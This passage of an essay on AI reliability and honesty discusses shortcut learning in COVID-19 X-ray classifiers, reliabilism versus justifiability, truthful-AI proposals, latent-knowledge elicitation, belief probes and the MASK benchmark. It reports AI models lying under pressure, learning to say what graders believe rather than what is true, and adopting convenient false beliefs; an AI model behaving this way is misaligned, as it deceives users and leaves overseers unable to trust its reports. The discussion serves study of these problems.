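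A calibration check would reveal the change, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 10% survived. But the hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new records. The model would then give patients with fast-growing tumours a 10% chance of survival, doctors would keep withholding treatment, and the forecast would be perfectly calibrated. Its calibration score would not show that 40% of these patients could have been alive.

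Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after they start using it. If patients with the same recorded facts survive as often as before, acting on the forecasts has not changed their survival rate. A forecast that guides treatment well should often stop matching the outcomes, because patients do better than it predicted.

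The original 40% forecast was true of patients who received radiotherapy, but the doctors read it as true of the patients whatever their treatment. To choose a treatment, they needed two forecasts, one with radiotherapy (40%) and one without (10%). The hospital's old records couldn't supply the second because everyone in them had received radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to judge a model by how its use affects patients, not only by how well it predicts.

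### Would you convict on a statistic?

A court usually asks about the past, where there is already a fact to get right. Suppose 100 prisoners are in a yard when a riot breaks out. A camera shows that 99 of them join in and one stands aside, but it doesn't show anybody's face. Prosecutors pick one prisoner and charge him. With no other evidence, the probability that he rioted is 99%. Most people would not convict him, but they might well convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 99% of the time. If 99% were enough, the court could convict all 100 prisoners one after another, knowing that one was innocent.

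Reference classes are a problem here too. Suppose two of the prisoners were on crutches, and the camera shows that the man who stood aside was one of them. Each man on crutches is now 50% likely to be guilty, and the other 98 prisoners are certainly guilty. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, warns that if nothing favours one way of classifying people over another, the parties to a case can manipulate the statistics. But this problem can't fully explain our reluctance, since most people still hesitate when nobody knows anything more about the prisoners.

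David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference between eyewitness and statistical evidence by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners rioted, and one of the 100 is on trial. If he had stood aside, a reliable eyewitness would probably not have said that she saw him rioting, and the court would not have believed that he did. But 99 of the 100 would still have rioted, so a court that relied on the statistic would have convicted him anyway.

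Sensitivity also explains why evidence isn't flawed just because it relies on statistics. A DNA match relies on statistics about how rare a profile is, but if somebody else had left the blood, the accused's profile probably wouldn't have matched it.

Those who think a high probability should be enough reply that courts exist to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. If 100 people are convicted on eyewitness evidence, each with a 95% probability of guilt, we should expect five to be innocent, compared with one of the 100 prisoners in the yard. It seems strange to prefer the method that punishes more innocent people because its evidence is of a better kind. The philosopher David Papineau argues in *The Disvalue of Knowledge* that caring whether courts know a defendant is guilty, and not only how probable guilt is, distorts how they use statistics.

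Enoch and colleagues accept much of this. They don't think courts should make more mistakes just to have knowledge. They defend sensitive evidence because it gives people a reason to obey the law. A prisoner who knows the court will convict everybody in the yard gains nothing by staying out of the riot. If the court insists on evidence that depends on what he did, staying out will probably protect him. This is a good reason for a court to refuse the statistic, but it doesn't make the charge against him any less likely to be true.

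The bank's forecasts are insensitive in the same way. The income-only model would have given our applicant 0.30 whether or not she was going to repay, because its input would have been the same. That is acceptable if the bank claims only that about 30% of people with her income default. But if a loan officer sees the score and writes "this applicant will default" in her file, he is making a claim about her, and the model would have given him the same score if that claim were false.

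## Is a right answer enough if it was reached the wrong way?

If the applicant does default, the loan officer who wrote "this applicant will default" was right, but only by luck. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, give a similar example of a machine that reads the time from a stopped clock. If the clock stopped at two and the machine reads it at 2pm, its output is correct, but it hasn't learned what time it is. They argue that a machine can likewise calculate a true probability by luck, without having learned it.

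### Sosa's archer

In *Knowing full well*, the American philosopher Ernest Sosa (2008) offers a way to describe what these lucky answers lack. He treats a belief as a performance, like an archer's shot, and judges it in three ways. A shot is accurate if it hits the target (Sosa means one hit, not a share of hits). It is adroit if it shows skill. It is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent.

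Sosa says that bridges and thermostats can also perform well or badly, so we can apply his test to a classifier without deciding whether it believes anything. Suppose a system examines a chest X-ray and outputs "COVID-19". The output is accurate if the patient has the disease, and adroit if the system is good at detecting the marks that the disease leaves in the lungs. But this patient's lungs may look clear, and the system may have mistaken the shadow of a rib for an infection. If she does have COVID-19, the output is right, but not because of the system's skill, and it raises the system's accuracy score as much as a skilful diagnosis would.

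### What the X-ray systems had learned

Early in the pandemic, several research teams reported that their systems could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built systems in the same way to find out what such systems were detecting. They suspected that the systems relied on shortcuts, which are features that are associated with the right answer in the test data but have nothing to do with what makes it right.

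The data made shortcuts likely. The X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a collection of 408 images, gathered from scientific papers and websites. The X-rays of people without the disease came from a collection of 112,120 images, all from one American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to get the right answer.

The systems did well on new images from the same two collections, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers trained systems on the Spanish images and tested them on the original two collections. Simpler models had the same problem. So did systems tested only on Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so faint or invisible cases couldn't explain the drop.

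The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a system's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image or the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two collections.

To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The lungs in both images stayed the same, but the system's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none of those swaps had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners multiplied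 the odds by about 700.

Many of the systems' correct answers were therefore not apt, at least as diagnoses. However, the markers were a dependable guide within those two collections, unlike a freak gust of wind. The systems resembled an archer who has only practised in a steady crosswind and hits the target every time on that range but misses everywhere else.

Some of the systems' answers probably depended partly on the lungs and partly on a marker. In a later book, Sosa allows for such mixed cases and counts a success as an achievement if it came "sufficiently through competence" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their systems' performance.

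They also warned that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, half the patients are men, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women have COVID-19. A system that labels every man positive and every woman negative will be 60% accurate at both hospitals without detecting the disease.

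These were early systems, but the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one type of model. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

Newer medical models can take an image and a written question together, and developers often test them with multiple-choice exams. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of such questions and found that a model could sometimes pick the right answer from the wording of the options, the patient's written history or text visible in the image. They then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of these cues. Accuracy on these fell to 5.21% for models that saw only the text, and to 12.33% for models that saw only the answer options. A high score on the older questions therefore doesn't show that a model used the images, although Wang and colleagues stress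 that their results don't mean models never do.

Another paper from 2026, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, found that training a model by rewarding right answers can make the problem worse. The training made medical models more accurate, but their answers depended less on the image. On questions that can't be answered properly without the image, one model did better when the researchers gave it the wrong image. Some models described what an image supposedly showed, but gave the same answer whichever image they received.

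### The case for reliability

Some philosophers would say that it doesn't matter how a system reaches its answers, as long as it is usually right. Their view develops process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make you another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine gives you no reason to expect another. A reliabilist can therefore reject the stopped clock because it is usually wrong, without examining its mechanism.

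Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which go through too many steps for anybody to check. On their view, computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Goldman doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons for thinking it is. Scientists can check that the program does the intended mathematics and that its results match measurements. They can also see whether different models agree, look at the method's past successes and failures, and consult experts. Durán has since extended the view to other kinds of algorithm.

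The ethicist Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without being sure why it works. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London thinks hospitals put patients at risk for no good reason when they insist on a less accurate system because their doctors can follow its reasoning.

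Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same point about paracetamol. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

But the comparison with drugs also shows that reliabilists need evidence that a system is reliable in the setting where it will be used. A trial tests a drug for a particular use, in patients like those who will take it. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that nothing guarantees in advance that a learned system's output will be correct. Any guarantee depends on conditions such as having enough data, and data that represent the setting where people will use the system. The COVID-19 systems had excellent scores but no evidence that they met such conditions.

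London accepts this requirement and discusses a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The system predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Like the radiotherapy forecasts, these predictions could be right only under the usual treatment, so using them to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. London proposes approving a system only for tasks on which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.

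Reliability also depends on who uses the output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a robot for exploring dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can lead one of them to mostly true beliefs and the other to many false ones. Schmidt and Blatt judge the reliability of the person and the machine together, and they argue that the reliability required depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

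### The case for reasons

Suppose a psychiatrist who is extremely good at predicting reoffending tells a parole board that a prisoner is still dangerous. If the prisoner asks why, the psychiatrist's record isn't much of an answer, because the prisoner wants to know what about her makes her dangerous.

Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. A system can recommend the right thing without basing its recommendation on what makes it right. Philosophers who defend "justifiability" think that people affected by a decision need the normative reasons above all.

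One of their examples is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Dave sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave belongs to an ethnic group whose members often have preferences and side effects that count against chemotherapy.

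The recommendation is right for Dave, but to see why, he needs to hear about the food. Hearing that it was partly due to his ethnicity wouldn't help. Defenders of justifiability therefore propose adding a second program that gives the reasons for a recommendation, even if the first program didn't use them.

A reliabilist might object that reasons are worth less than a good record. Suppose system A is right about 99% of patients, and system B is right about 80% but gives reasons. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, A is right about 96% of the time, so the reliabilist sees little point in listening to B. Those who defend the value of reasons answer that B's reasons may include a decisive fact about this patient that A has missed. A's record is an average over many patients, and it may be much worse for patients like this one.

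This is a good answer when B's reason is sound. But B also gives reasons in the 20% of cases where it is wrong, and some of those reasons will be persuasive. The defenders reply that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than in their own, and that a false conclusion usually rests on a factual error or a bad inference. That is plausible for an expert with time to check, but less so for a busy one.

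Reasonable-sounding explanations can also hide unfairness. The defenders imagine a bank whose system refuses Black applicants with credit scores below 720 but refuses similar White applicants only if their scores are below 660. Either standard might be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so no single refusal letter looks suspicious. The defenders accept that someone would have to compare the letters regularly to find the inconsistency.

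### What if the case had been slightly different?

One way to compare reliability with justifiability is to ask whether the system would still have been right if the case had been slightly different. The answer should stay the same if we alter an irrelevant detail, but change if we alter one that matters. The marker swap altered an irrelevant detail. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) alters one that matters, replacing one medical term in a correct description of an image to test whether a model detects the error.

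Paracetamol does well on this test. It relieves pain in people who differ in many ways, so its success with one patient doesn't depend on something peculiar to that patient. London is therefore right that a process can be good enough to rely on before anyone can explain it.

But a good overall record can hide a failure. Babic and colleagues imagine a system for allocating donated organs that is fair and transparent, except that it lowers a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Suppose one patient in 200 drives such a car, and one in ten of those gets an unfair decision. The system then treats 1,999 of every 2,000 patients fairly, and few tests would detect the problem. Changing the colour of the car in some test patients' records could reveal it quickly.

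Dave's system also fails on its own. If Dave had belonged to the same ethnic group but cared little about food, it might still have recommended palliative care, which would have been wrong. But suppose the second program mentions food, and Susan asks Dave how much it matters to him. If he says he would give it up for another year with his family, she can reject the recommendation. Susan and the programs together can therefore get both versions of the case right, but only if she asks. If she copies the program's reason into his file without asking, that reason may be false.

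So giving reasons can make a decision more reliable, if somebody checks them against the facts about the person. A reliabilist can accept this and treat altered cases as extra evidence about how reliable a system is. But a tester has to know which changes to try. Saliency maps gave DeGrave and colleagues reason to try swapping the markers, so some insight into how the system worked helped them measure its reliability.

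Babic and colleagues are sceptical of popular tools that explain a system's output after the fact. Many of these tools fit a simple formula to a complicated system near one case, but the formula can't match the system across all cases. That is a good reason not to give a refused applicant the formula as the explanation. It may still help a tester, who can change the feature it points to and see whether the output changes.

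Almost any system will fail after some small change, and the test doesn't set a threshold for how many failures are too many. It can also be unclear which changes matter. If a hospital's markers were correlated with the disease, a system that relied on them would work there until something changed, such as the X-ray equipment. The hospital could rely on the system only if it had some reason to expect the correlation to last.

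### Can a machine take care to be right?

Someone can be right for the right reason and still lack Williams's virtue of Accuracy, if she took too little care. Sosa makes a related distinction with a hunter who, unlike an archer in a competition, chooses when to shoot and sometimes does better not to. Suppose she has been drinking and shoots in a storm. If she is still just sober enough to aim well and the wind happens to drop, she may hit the target through skill, which makes the shot apt even though she was careless to take it.

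A machine could do much of what a careful hunter or doctor does. The 2025 paper on X-ray quality describes free software that checks and standardizes images and flags some for human review. A diagnostic system could run similar checks before answering. It could decline to judge images unlike those its makers tested it on, and request another test when the result might change its answer. It could do this as thoroughly for the last patient of the day as for the first.

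But performing these checks doesn't show that the machine cares about being right. Sosa notes that a thermostat has an aim but isn't motivated by it. Holding a torch near one can make it turn on the air conditioning in a cool room, but the heat is its "reason" only metaphorically. A learned system that relies on markers may look lazy in the same metaphorical sense, but we have no evidence that these classifiers were tempted to take the easy way. During training, the program kept changes that lowered the loss, and using the markers lowered it.

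The people who build such systems, however, can be tempted to save effort. Combining two existing collections of X-rays was easier than gathering images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals in the same way, and a high score made it tempting to stop checking. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) suggests that more careful collection helps. It used programs that each looked for one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public set of X-rays assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast indicated which patients had COVID-19. Three sets curated by medical professionals had neither problem, though they could have had other shortcuts that nobody tested for.

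Since Williams thought that a team could have the virtues of truth, we can ask whether a system's makers showed Accuracy in building it. This is harder to answer when the work is divided among many people. Schmidt and Blatt say that hundreds of developers may have contributed to the rescue robot's software, often without any record of how well they tested their parts. A police officer can't check all that, so she has to rely on independent certifiers and industry standards. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that philosophers haven't yet explained this situation well. Some accounts cover systems that nobody can fully inspect, and others cover who counts as the agent when people depend on instruments, but none covers both.

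A system like the X-ray classifier can have checks built in, but people are the ones taking care when they decide what it should check, how many errors are acceptable, and whether a surprisingly high score deserves another look. A more capable system might take on more of that care by making some of these choices itself. Whether it would also have Williams's virtue depends on whether it has beliefs of its own and can want them to be true.

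## Does a truthful system have to believe what it says?

If a loan officer wrongly tells an applicant that her debts come to 40% of her income, we can ask whether he believed it. If he did, he made a mistake, and if he didn't, he lied. This question is much harder to ask about a chatbot that gives her the same wrong figure. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by proposing that society judge AI mainly by whether what it says is true (truthfulness), not by whether it believes what it says (honesty).

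### The case for judging only what a system says

People can check whether a system's statements are true without examining how it works. If a chatbot tells a customer that a loan costs 6% a year, an inspector can compare that figure with the contract. To find out whether the chatbot believed the figure, the inspector would have to locate a belief among billions of fitted numbers. A developer who wanted to avoid a test of belief could make the system even harder to interpret.

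It can also be unclear whose beliefs count. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know is false. We might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't. Likewise, an AI service built from many connected systems could produce a falsehood even if none of them said anything it disbelieved. Under a truth standard, the company that built the service could still be held accountable.

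Their most unusual argument is that a test of honesty encourages what they call strategic delusion. Suppose a bank trains a chatbot to sell home insurance, rewarding it for sales and penalizing it for saying anything it doesn't believe. The sentence "this policy covers floods" increases sales but is false. If the chatbot knows this, it must either lose sales or fail the honesty check, but if it has come to believe the sentence, it can make the sales and pass. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. A developer could also plant the belief on purpose, and a more advanced system might change its own beliefs whenever a falsehood would be useful. The loan officer who vouched for his football friend had a similar fault, since he was sincere only because he hadn't checked.

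No system could state only truths, so Evans and colleagues propose that systems avoid negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised that. Those judging a statement should consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much care the subject requires, but not why the system made the statement. If the bank's own records show that the applicant's debts are 30% of her income, a chatbot that tells her they are 40% has been negligent. If a credit agency with a good record supplied the wrong figure, the chatbot's statement is just as false but probably not negligent. The standard therefore has something in common with Williams's virtue of Accuracy, since it requires a system to notice what a careful system would have noticed, whether or not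 it cares about getting things right.

A system could obey the rule and still mislead people with true statements, like the woman who said that "someone" had been opening your mail. Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether independent auditors would judge that the system had misled you in the last three minutes. The system would then have to admit that it had, tell a plain falsehood or refuse to answer, and a refusal should itself make people suspicious. Follow-up questions only help users who think to ask them.

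### Who decides what is true?

Somebody has to judge whether the statements are true, and no judge is always right. Evans and colleagues worry that a government or another powerful group could take over the judging body and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even honest judges might entrench a mistaken consensus if every AI system had to repeat it.

Their remedy is to penalize overconfidence on questions that the judges can't settle. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so a system that flatly says they don't would be penalized. It could instead say that it reads the evidence that way but many people disagree. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost all scientists disagree. Evans and colleagues also want judges to keep reviewing their decisions and to rely little on precedent. They draw ideas for organizing this work from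 courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets.

This protects unpopular opinions, but it could encourage companies to add caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect that users would find this irritating and choose other systems. That seems likely for everyday questions, though a bank's lawyers may care more about avoiding penalties than about irritating users.

A harder problem arises when the system knows more than the judges. Evans and colleagues compare this to asking a hunter-gatherer to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Judges who penalize claims they can't verify deprive people of what the system knows, but if they accept them, they are no longer checking whether the system is truthful.

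### The case for honesty

People consult experts because they can't check everything an expert says. They want her own view, so they are asking her to be honest. She can always do that, even though she will sometimes be wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether developers could train an AI system to be honest in this way about latent facts, meaning those hidden from the people asking.

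Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a weather station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports, so they can easily grade an answer about the temperature. But they also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The reporter can only infer this from the other measurements, and the developers can't look up the right answer.

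An answer is truthful, on their definition, if it matches the actual weather. It is honest if it is the reporter's best guess. More exactly, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer z,

P(y | report) ≥ P(z | report)

where P stands for the probabilities in the reporter's own model of the world. Suppose the report leads it to think that sun is 60% likely, cloud 30% and fog 10%. "It was sunny" is then honest even if the day was foggy. It may also sound more confident than a 60% chance deserves, in which case Evans and colleagues could call it negligent. Friedl and colleagues define honesty by best guesses because chatbots mostly make plain statements, whereas the proper scoring rules that reward honest forecasts ask for probabilities.

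An honest answer can be false because the speaker's information is wrong, or because false beliefs lead the speaker to misjudge good information. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he passes on one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks somebody has bribed them, so he ignores their advice and disallows a good goal.

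Honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem arises. The available information must settle the answer completely, so that a correct model of the world would give it a probability of 1, and the system must be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier proof that any system performing almost perfectly however its environment changes must have a nearly correct model of how that environment works. Once the system's model is good enough to give the right answer a probability above one half, its best guess is always true.

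The requirement about information is so strict that linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it. A loan application doesn't meet it either. Of the bank's ten past customers with identical records, nine repaid and one defaulted, so even a perfect model's honest answers would sometimes be false.

### Training a system to please its graders

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the system is sometimes wrong. If a perfect video review checks every call after the match, a referee who wants a good record should always make the call he thinks is most likely correct. The weather reporter's developers can't check perfectly whether the sun was shining, so they have to reward whatever they judge to be correct.

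Suppose the developers assume that warm days are sunny. After a warm but humid day, the reporter puts the chance that it was sunny at 30%, but the chance that the developers will believe it was sunny at 95%. Answering "sunny" therefore gives it a 95% chance of a reward, while its honest answer, "not sunny", gives it only a 5% chance. Friedl and colleagues prove that when graders make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training will say what the graders would think. They call such a system an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect, because the system can't exploit them.

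Better grading doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the developers train the reporter only on days whose weather they judge correctly. A reporter that gives its own best guess and one that predicts the developers' opinion will give the same answers and receive the same rewards. Their answers will differ only when somebody later asks about a day that the developers would misjudge. If nothing else in the training favors the honest reporter, it may produce the one that predicts the developers' opinion.

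Friedl and colleagues give a more practical example in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Even if all the labels are right, a system trained on them could learn to recognise either faulty code or code that the engineer would call faulty. The difference would matter when someone submitted code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem about perfect graders shows only that such training can fail, and gives no estimate of how often. It covers methods that do not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training. It would not apply to a method that happened to favour honest systems, and might not apply to one that examined a system's inner workings as well as its answers.

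The model also simplifies real life by assuming that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one of them, and that the system never misreads its input. The proofs about capable systems and predictable mistakes hold for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on what the world is like and an answer doesn't change the facts on which its grade depends. The last condition is met for a question about yesterday's sunshine, but it can fail for a bank's forecast, which may affect whether a customer defaults.

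The result is as much a problem for Evans and colleagues as for supporters of honesty. If developers train a system to satisfy a panel of truth judges, it may learn to say what the panel accepts rather than what is true. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues recommend research on making AI systems more transparent, but examining a system to find out what it really believes only makes sense if it has beliefs.

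### Does a language model believe anything?

Some philosophers define beliefs by how someone is disposed to behave, and others by what the person's mind represents. On either view, a machine might have beliefs without being conscious.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating something inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model knows about, and coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should also work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it when producing answers. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne stress that a model can meet such conditions to different degrees.

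Researchers look for belief-like states with a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model while the model processes a sentence. They train the probe on sentences labelled true or false, then test whether it can classify new ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the probes' accuracy depended on what the model had learned. On sentences about animals, their probes separated true from false perfectly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the weights the model had learned in training with random ones, the probes did little better than chance.

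Bao and colleagues then tested coherence by training probes on positive sentences and trying them on negative ones. A probe trained on sentences like "a sparrow is a bird" should also work on "a sparrow is not a bird". Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier probes failed this test, but Bao and colleagues found that the result depended on the model. Probes failed on all six subjects in the oldest and smallest model, but succeeded on four in two others and on all six in the most capable, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. They concluded that the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes. A probe only had to beat chance to succeed, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more coherently.

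There is also evidence that models use these states. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed the models' internal numbers along the direction a probe had identified. The models then treated false statements as true, or true ones as false.

These results make it reasonable to say that some language models have something like beliefs. But they don't show that a probe would find what a model believes when people don't know the answer. Researchers train probes on sentences that people have classified as true or false, and for those sentences, what is true and what people consider true are almost always the same. A probe could have learned to detect either, just as the weather reporter could have learned to report the weather or what its developers think the weather is.

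### When a chatbot answers, is anyone asserting anything?

A lie also requires somebody to assert something. Bernard Williams doubted in 1973 that a machine could assert anything, because he tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

Iwan Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. Developers train them to be informative. Unlike a clock or a recorded announcement, chatbots can switch between stating facts, telling stories and asking questions. They also defend what they said, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows it was wrong.

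The objections are that chatbots might not understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what their listeners think, or be subject to the rules of assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn base the last objection on the fact that people who say false things lose credibility, which is bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after users report enough wrong readings by pressing a button. It responds to criticism, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could harm, and they think the same is true of current chatbots.

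One compromise is to treat a machine's output as somebody else's assertion. Philip Nickel compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour, where the request is his even though she says the words. This proxy view suits a bank that has a system write its letters and takes responsibility for their contents. If a letter gives the baker's unstable income as the reason for refusing him a loan when the branch has run out of money to lend, the bank has told him something false. Whether it lied would depend on what the people responsible knew.

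The proxy view is less convincing for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company that built it chose or approved its answer to, say, a question about minimum wages. Williams and Bayne add that a representative who is free to choose her own words makes assertions herself, at least about what her employer thinks. If a chatbot has that much freedom, all the earlier objections apply again.

Another compromise treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, like children using a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots and calculators in the same category. They prefer to compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part, so they call her answer proto-assertion. They don't claim that chatbots are like toddlers in other respects.

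People who find this too fussy can say that chatbots make quasi-assertions, which serve the same purpose as assertions. Passengers learn about a gate change from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer produces the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects this answer, arguing that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. The speaker takes the listener's goals into account and tries to get things right for her. Almotahari calls this a kind of respect, and thinks that anyone who shows it in a shared activity is owed it in return. He thinks we don't owe it to current language models, and concludes that they don't show it and can't assert anything.

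Almotahari's argument helps explain why it feels different to be told something by a person. It doesn't show that we can't learn from a chatbot, and he suggests that language models may transmit knowledge the way reliable clocks do. Transmitting knowledge reliably is enough for a truth standard like that of Evans and colleagues. The passengers need to be told the right gate, and someone should be accountable if the announcement is wrong.

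### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

We can test whether chatbots know what assertion requires of a speaker, whether or not they make assertions themselves. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

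Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested this on 12 language models in *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026). They wrote 200 pairs of sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker named Robin to say them. Nearly all the models judged as people do, rating the first kind as odd but less odd than the plain contradiction. Rewording the sentences made little difference. In another version, Robin's teacher asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. This raised the models' acceptance of the first kind of sentence by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

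The researchers also tested whether the models reached these judgements by considering Robin's beliefs. They asked each model what she would say in various situations, and separately what situation she was probably in when she said something. In one situation, engineers have shown that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted she would say that it wasn't safe, following the rule that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence. They ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when several of the same models were told she had said exactly that, they judged that she might well be in this situation. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering.

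The models' written reasoning suggests why, since Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a rule that speakers must follow, though they warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. The test questions were also only about Robin, and a model could have learned that people should believe what they assert and still assert things it doesn't believe.

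### Putting honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* tests whether a model says what it believes. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The tester gives the model a reason to say something false about the fact, for example by having it write material for somebody who would benefit from the falsehood. Separately, the tester asks about the fact three times in a neutral way, and adds two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second model only records which answer each reply gives to the factual question. A program compares the first model's belief with its answer under pressure, and a contradiction counts as a lie.

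The test separates lying from ignorance. A model that always says the poverty rate was 4% is inaccurate but honest. One that says 11.4% when asked neutrally but 4% in a press release has lied. If a model avoids the question or has no consistent belief, the test doesn't record a lie.

Under pressure, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten models in the main comparison, in 26.6%. None of the models gave a clearly honest answer more than 46% of the time. The researchers also ranked 27 models by how much computation had gone into training them. Models trained with more computation were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but they tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 opposite ones.) Testing accuracy alone would therefore have given a misleading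 picture of honesty. The correlation doesn't show that more computation causes lying, because the models also differed in how their developers had trained them.

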